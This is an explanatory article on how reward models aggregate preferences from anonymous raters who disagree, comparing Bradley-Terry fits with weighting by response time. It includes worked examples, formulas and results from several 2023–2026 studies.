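A reward model usually learns from many raters, and the dataset often doesn't record who gave which answer. When raters want different things, the developer has to decide what a single reward should represent. One natural candidate is the average of all the raters' rewards, which economists call the utilitarian criterion, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices generally doesn't learn that average.

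### What pooled choices converge to

Suppose many raters with a = 1 compare the same two answers. Most slightly prefer the first, and a minority strongly prefer the second:

| Raters | Drift | Pick the first | Average choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 0.4 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Minority (20%) | −3 | 0.2% | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | −0.28 on average | 55% | 0.10 | 0.83 |

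The average drift is negative, so the second answer is better by the utilitarian criterion. But 55% of choices go to the first, and a Bradley-Terry learner that knows the boundary infers a gap of +0.11. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the choice share, because a rater can vote against an answer only once, however much they dislike it. If the minority's drift were −30, the average would fall to −5.68 and the first answer would still get 55% of the choices.

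The ratio of average choice to average decision time is also positive, at +0.13. Each rater's average choice is their drift times their mean decision time (with a = 1), so the pooled ratio is an average of drifts weighted by mean decision time. The minority decides about three times as fast as the majority, so each of its members counts about a third as much. The orthogonal and quadratic losses for reward models converge to this ratio, so they would also get the sign wrong.

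With more than two options, the result also depends on which pairs raters see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the data cover all pairs equally, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater. One type attaches rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to answers A, B and C, and the other attaches 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward, at 5. A and B almost tie, but A beats C more often than B does (57% versus 52%). If C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, the model ranks B first. At 4% it ranks A first, and more data would not change this.

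Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to see how common such reversals might be. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

### Why choices alone are not enough

If every rater had a drift of 0.11, 55% of choices would also go to the first answer. This population and the divided one therefore can't be told apart from pooled choices, even though their average drifts have opposite signs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for raters who never err, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to raters whose choices are noisy.

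Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain what is missing. If some observable event had a probability that rose in a straight line with a rater's reward, a developer could count how often it happened and so estimate the average reward. The probability of a choice follows an S-shaped curve instead. They measure the damage by distortion, the highest possible average reward divided by the average reward a method achieves, in the worst population. With rewards between 0 and 1 and one choice per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

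(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited data. For β = 2, which corresponds to a = 1, this is 1.31.

Choice data can give a better estimate of average preferences when combined with an extra assumption or extra information. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that rewards vary symmetrically around their average, so that in every pair the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward. The model is therefore trained to agree with as many individual choices as possible, instead of matching choice probabilities. In simulations of language-model training with artificial personas, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method would not help with the divided raters above, because their preferences are far from symmetric.

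Shirali and colleagues consider a developer who can show each pair to a panel with one rater of every type. If the developer keeps only unanimous panels, the odds that a panel favours the first option are exp(2a × the sum of the drifts). In the example, a panel of four majority raters and one minority rater is 16 times as likely to agree on the second answer as on the first, which gives exactly the right average of −0.28. But fewer than 1% of panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss that trains the chatbot directly on such data is guaranteed to find the right answer if it also uses the split panels.

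### A weight for every response time

Response times reveal that the population is divided. Among raters who decide at time 0.1, only 28% pick the first answer, because most of these fast raters belong to the minority. The share rises to 67% among those who decide at time 1. If all raters had the same drift, it would be 55% at every response time.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (May 2026), Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan use this information to estimate the average drift from one answer per rater. They multiply each choice by a weight w(T) that depends on the decision time, and average the results. For a boundary a, the weight is

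w(t) = Σ (k²a²/t − 1) exp(−k²a²/(2t)) / Σ ± ka exp(−k²a²/(2t))

where k runs over 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. For fast decisions this is very close to a/t − 1/a. With a = 1, the weights are:

| Decision time | Weight w | 1/T, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

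A slow answer gets a weight near zero, and a very fast one gets a weight much larger than any plausible drift. A single weighted answer is therefore a poor estimate of that rater's drift, but the average over many answers from raters with the same drift converges to the true value. The simpler estimate c/T is too large on average.

Choice and decision time are independent once the drift is fixed, so the average of c·w(T) is tanh(av) times the average weight. This equals v only if the average weight is v/tanh(av). When a = 1, the required average is 1.05 for the majority and 3.01 for the minority.

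The decision times of a rater with drift v have the density

f(t) cosh(av) exp(−v²t/2)

where f is the density for a rater with no preference. The requirement then becomes

∫ w(t) f(t) exp(−v²t/2) dt = v / sinh(av)

for every v. The left side is the Laplace transform of w(t)f(t), which averages a function after shrinking its later values exponentially. A function's Laplace transform determines the function, and the right side is the transform of a known series. Dividing that series by f gives w, and no other smooth weight works for every drift. With choices alone there is no solution, because a choice has only two possible values, and the average of anything computed from it follows the same S-shaped curve.

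Each rater's weighted answer averages to that rater's drift, so the average over all raters is the average drift. In the example, the majority contributes 0.8 × 0.4 and the minority 0.2 × (−3), which gives −0.28. But one weighted answer has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so it takes about 280 answers to this pair before the estimate is typically two standard errors below zero.

### Finding the boundary from the fastest answers

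The weight depends on the boundary distance a, which the developer doesn't know. The researchers assume that all raters share the same a and estimate it from how rare very fast answers are. In a very short time, drift barely moves the evidence, so the evidence can reach a boundary only if noise happens to push it there. The probability of that depends mainly on a.

They calculate L(λ), the average of exp(−λT) over all answers. When λ is large, only the fastest answers contribute, and

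log L(λ) ≈ −a√(2λ) + a constant

The constant depends on the unknown drifts, but it cancels when one compares λ with 4λ:

a ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

In the example, L(18) = 0.00915 and L(72) = 0.0000277 together give 0.97. Ignoring the constant and using L(18) alone would give 0.78. The researchers set λ to (log n)^1.5 for n answers, or about 18 for 1,000 answers. They prove that the estimates of the boundary and the average drift converge to the true values as n grows.

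The method is fragile because L(72) depends mostly on answers faster than 0.1, which make up only about 7 in 1,000 here. If one rater in 1,000 accidentally clicks at time 0.01, the estimated boundary drops from 0.97 to 0.49. Even with the correct boundary, that click would have a weight of 99. A developer would need to remove accidental clicks without removing the fast, strong preferences the method relies on.

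### Many pairs and one answer from each rater

Reward learning needs estimates for many different pairs. If each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features, with different weights for each rater, the average drift for a pair is the same sum with the average weights. The developer can treat each c·w(T) as a noisy measurement of this drift and run an ordinary linear regression on the feature differences. This works with one answer per pair, whereas a regression on ratios of average choice to average time needs several. Raters' preferences must be unrelated to which pairs they see. If chemistry questions go only to chemists, for example, the regression mixes up the effect of the subject with the effect of who answered.

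The researchers tested this on simulated diffusion raters with a = 1.25. In one set, everyone compared the same two options, and the drifts averaged 0.25. In the other, options had four features, and the weights came from four different distributions. The error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling as the data grew, even with the true boundary. The error of the new estimate kept falling, and it was only moderately larger when the boundary was estimated too.

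These simulated raters disagreed only mildly. When drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, Bradley-Terry converged to 0.22 instead of the mean of 0.25, which is the right sign and only about 11% too low. Its estimates are also less noisy, so its expected error here should be smaller with fewer than about 2,000 answers, even if the new method is given the boundary. The weights have a much larger advantage when a minority has strong preferences, as in the 80/20 example.

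The test on real people used the choices between money now and money later that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan had analysed in 2025. The researchers pooled 13,793 answers from 98 people, sampled from the pool without using anyone's identity, and estimated the average weights on money and delay. They measured accuracy by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions. Both methods came close to the target. With 5,000 answers, the new estimate had a similarity of about 0.998, or an angle of about 3.6 degrees, while Bradley-Terry levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, or about 6.5 degrees.

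The target was an average of Bradley-Terry models, each fitted to one person's choices. Such a fit multiplies a person's rewards by 2a, so cautious people count more in the target than they would in a true average. The experiment shows that response times can help recover roughly this target from anonymous data. It doesn't show that either the target or the recovered estimate is the true average reward.

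### One boundary and no reading time

The experiment with money also treated the whole response time as decision time. The researchers point out that a constant non-decision time t0 adds 3t0√(λ/2) to the boundary estimate, an error that grows with the amount of data. If people took half a second to read the amounts and press a key, the estimated boundary would be about 5 too high at 5,000 answers. A boundary that large makes the new weight almost proportional to 1/T, so the experiment may have tested something closer to a plain regression of c/T than to the new weight.

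When t0 is constant, the researchers' correction recovers both a and t0 by comparing L at λ, 4λ and 9λ, but it needs even rarer answers. In the 80/20 example with λ = 18, L at 9λ depends mostly on decisions faster than 0.06, which are about one in 5,000 decisions.

The correction does not account for differences in reading time between pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers suggest adding a feature such as length, so that the difficulty of reading becomes part of the drift. But a drift term pushes the rater towards one of the two answers, whereas reading time delays the choice of either.

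Raters also differ in caution. The researchers prove that the boundary estimate then converges to the smallest boundary in the population, because the least careful raters give the fastest answers. As a result, more careful raters contribute very little to the drift estimate. With weights calculated for a = 1, a rater with a = 2 and a drift of 0.5 contributes only 0.06 on average. If half the raters have these values and the other half have a = 1 and a drift of −0.2, the true average drift is 0.15, but the drift estimate converges to −0.07. An estimate from choices alone would have the correct sign here.

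Using separate boundaries for groups that the developer can identify, such as users of different interfaces, would reduce this error but would not account for differences within a group. In the MultiPref dataset of chatbot comparisons, Kaufmann and colleagues found that comparing response times only within the same rater made very little difference to the reward model, even when they also compared only texts of similar length. This is weak evidence that differences between raters are harmless, because response times were hardly useful in that dataset.

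### Comparing one person's rewards with another's

An average of drifts is meaningful only if a drift of 1 represents the same strength of preference in everyone. This assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which economists have long disputed. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that uses only people's rankings can satisfy a short list of basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cites a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which showed that the utilitarian criterion can be used once people's utilities are comparable to some degree, and proposes response time as the measure that makes the comparison possible.

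One argument in favour is that a developer who trains a single reward model can't avoid weighing people against each other. Aouad and colleagues show that, when rewards are weighted sums of features and the differences between options are Gaussian, the Bradley-Terry estimate is proportional to an average in which people with more predictable choices count less. A strong preference therefore reduces a person's influence, which few people would defend as a principle. Response times at least provide a measure of preference strength that is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale.

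The main objection is that the diffusion model alone does not make drifts comparable between raters, since multiplying one person's rewards, boundary and noise by the same factor leaves their predicted choices and response times unchanged. Drifts become comparable only when the analyst assumes that everyone has the same noise, or the same boundary in units of reward. Data on choices and response times cannot test either assumption.

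The assumption is also doubtful in practice. A chemist who spots an error at once has a higher drift than a novice who cares just as much about accuracy. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. For low-income students, that information could decide whether they can afford college. Response times would correct the result only if those students chose quickly, and a student who has never heard of the grant might hesitate.

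Even if we could measure the strength of preferences accurately, we would still have to decide how to use the measurements. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that the Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences, and the new weights give raters another way to gain influence. In the 80/20 example, a rater who always answers at time 0.1 counts as much as about 22 majority raters. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward as the natural choice, but call the choice of weights a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

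Raters seem most likely to be equally noisy when they have similar expertise and judge short, familiar options. When raters vary more, a developer could adjust for each person's general speed, but would need several answers from each person and a record of who gave them.

### Adapting to one person instead of averaging

A developer can avoid the comparison by predicting each person's preferences separately, as Sun and colleagues do in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (May 2026). Their language model uses examples of a new person's choices to adapt to that person without further training.

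They prove that a simplified version of such a model can fail on people unlike those in its training data, even with unlimited examples. The simplified model multiplies each choice c by the pair's feature differences, averages the results over the examples, and applies a fixed linear transformation learned in training. Suppose there is one feature, which always differs by one unit, and the new person gives it a weight of θ. With a = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1, the average is tanh(θ/2), or 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.995 for θ = 6. A transformation that is correct for θ = 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it gives 2.15 instead of 6 when θ = 6.

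Response times remove the nonlinearity because the ratio of average choice to average decision time is v/a, which is proportional to θ. One linear transformation therefore works for everyone. To estimate this ratio, the method averages the choices and times of several people who share the same preferences and answer the same pairs. A developer with anonymous data could not arrange this.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only the linear model. In the example, the average tanh(θ/2) determines θ exactly, and a model that could compute the inverse function would recover it. Their simulations also included GPT-2, a small language model that is not limited to linear transformations. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted choices:

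| Model and data | People like those in training | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy for unfamiliar people and slightly reduced it for familiar ones. GPT-2's poor result without response times may reflect a lack of varied training data, since the choices contain enough information. In the data on real food gambles, the gain for unfamiliar people fell from 7.4 to 2.4 percentage points when the model was given 4 examples instead of 16.
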